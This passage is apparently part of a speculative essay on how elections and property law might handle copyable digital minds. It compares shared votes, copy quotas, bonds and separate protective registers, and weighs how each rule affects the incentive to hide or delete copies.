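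A shared-vote rule prevents hidden copies from changing an election even if monitoring fails, because a mind that isn't on the electoral roll can't vote. Ada would gain votes only by registering her copies under false identities, and an electoral office can check ancestry at registration without searching every computer in the country. A quota on copying doesn't offer this protection if every mind that comes forward receives a full vote.

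Even a rule that works would harm hidden copies. If Ada loses half her vote by registering a copy, she has a reason not to report it, and an unregistered copy may be unable to sign a lease or ask the police for help. Her reason is fairly weak, since half a vote rarely changes anything. A bond of 18,000 or a ban on copying gives her a much stronger one, so limits on copying will probably drive more minds into hiding than shared votes will.

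Harsh penalties also put illegal clones in danger. If the maker of an illegal clone would lose his property and his vote to it once it was discovered, he can protect himself by deleting it first. The same penalty gives the clone a strong reason to report him, but it can't reach a court if he keeps it on an isolated computer.

A state could lower these risks by keeping the register that protects copies separate from the electoral roll. A maker would lose no votes or money by reporting a copy to the protective register. The copy itself could then claim its share of the vote, whether or not Ada wanted it to.
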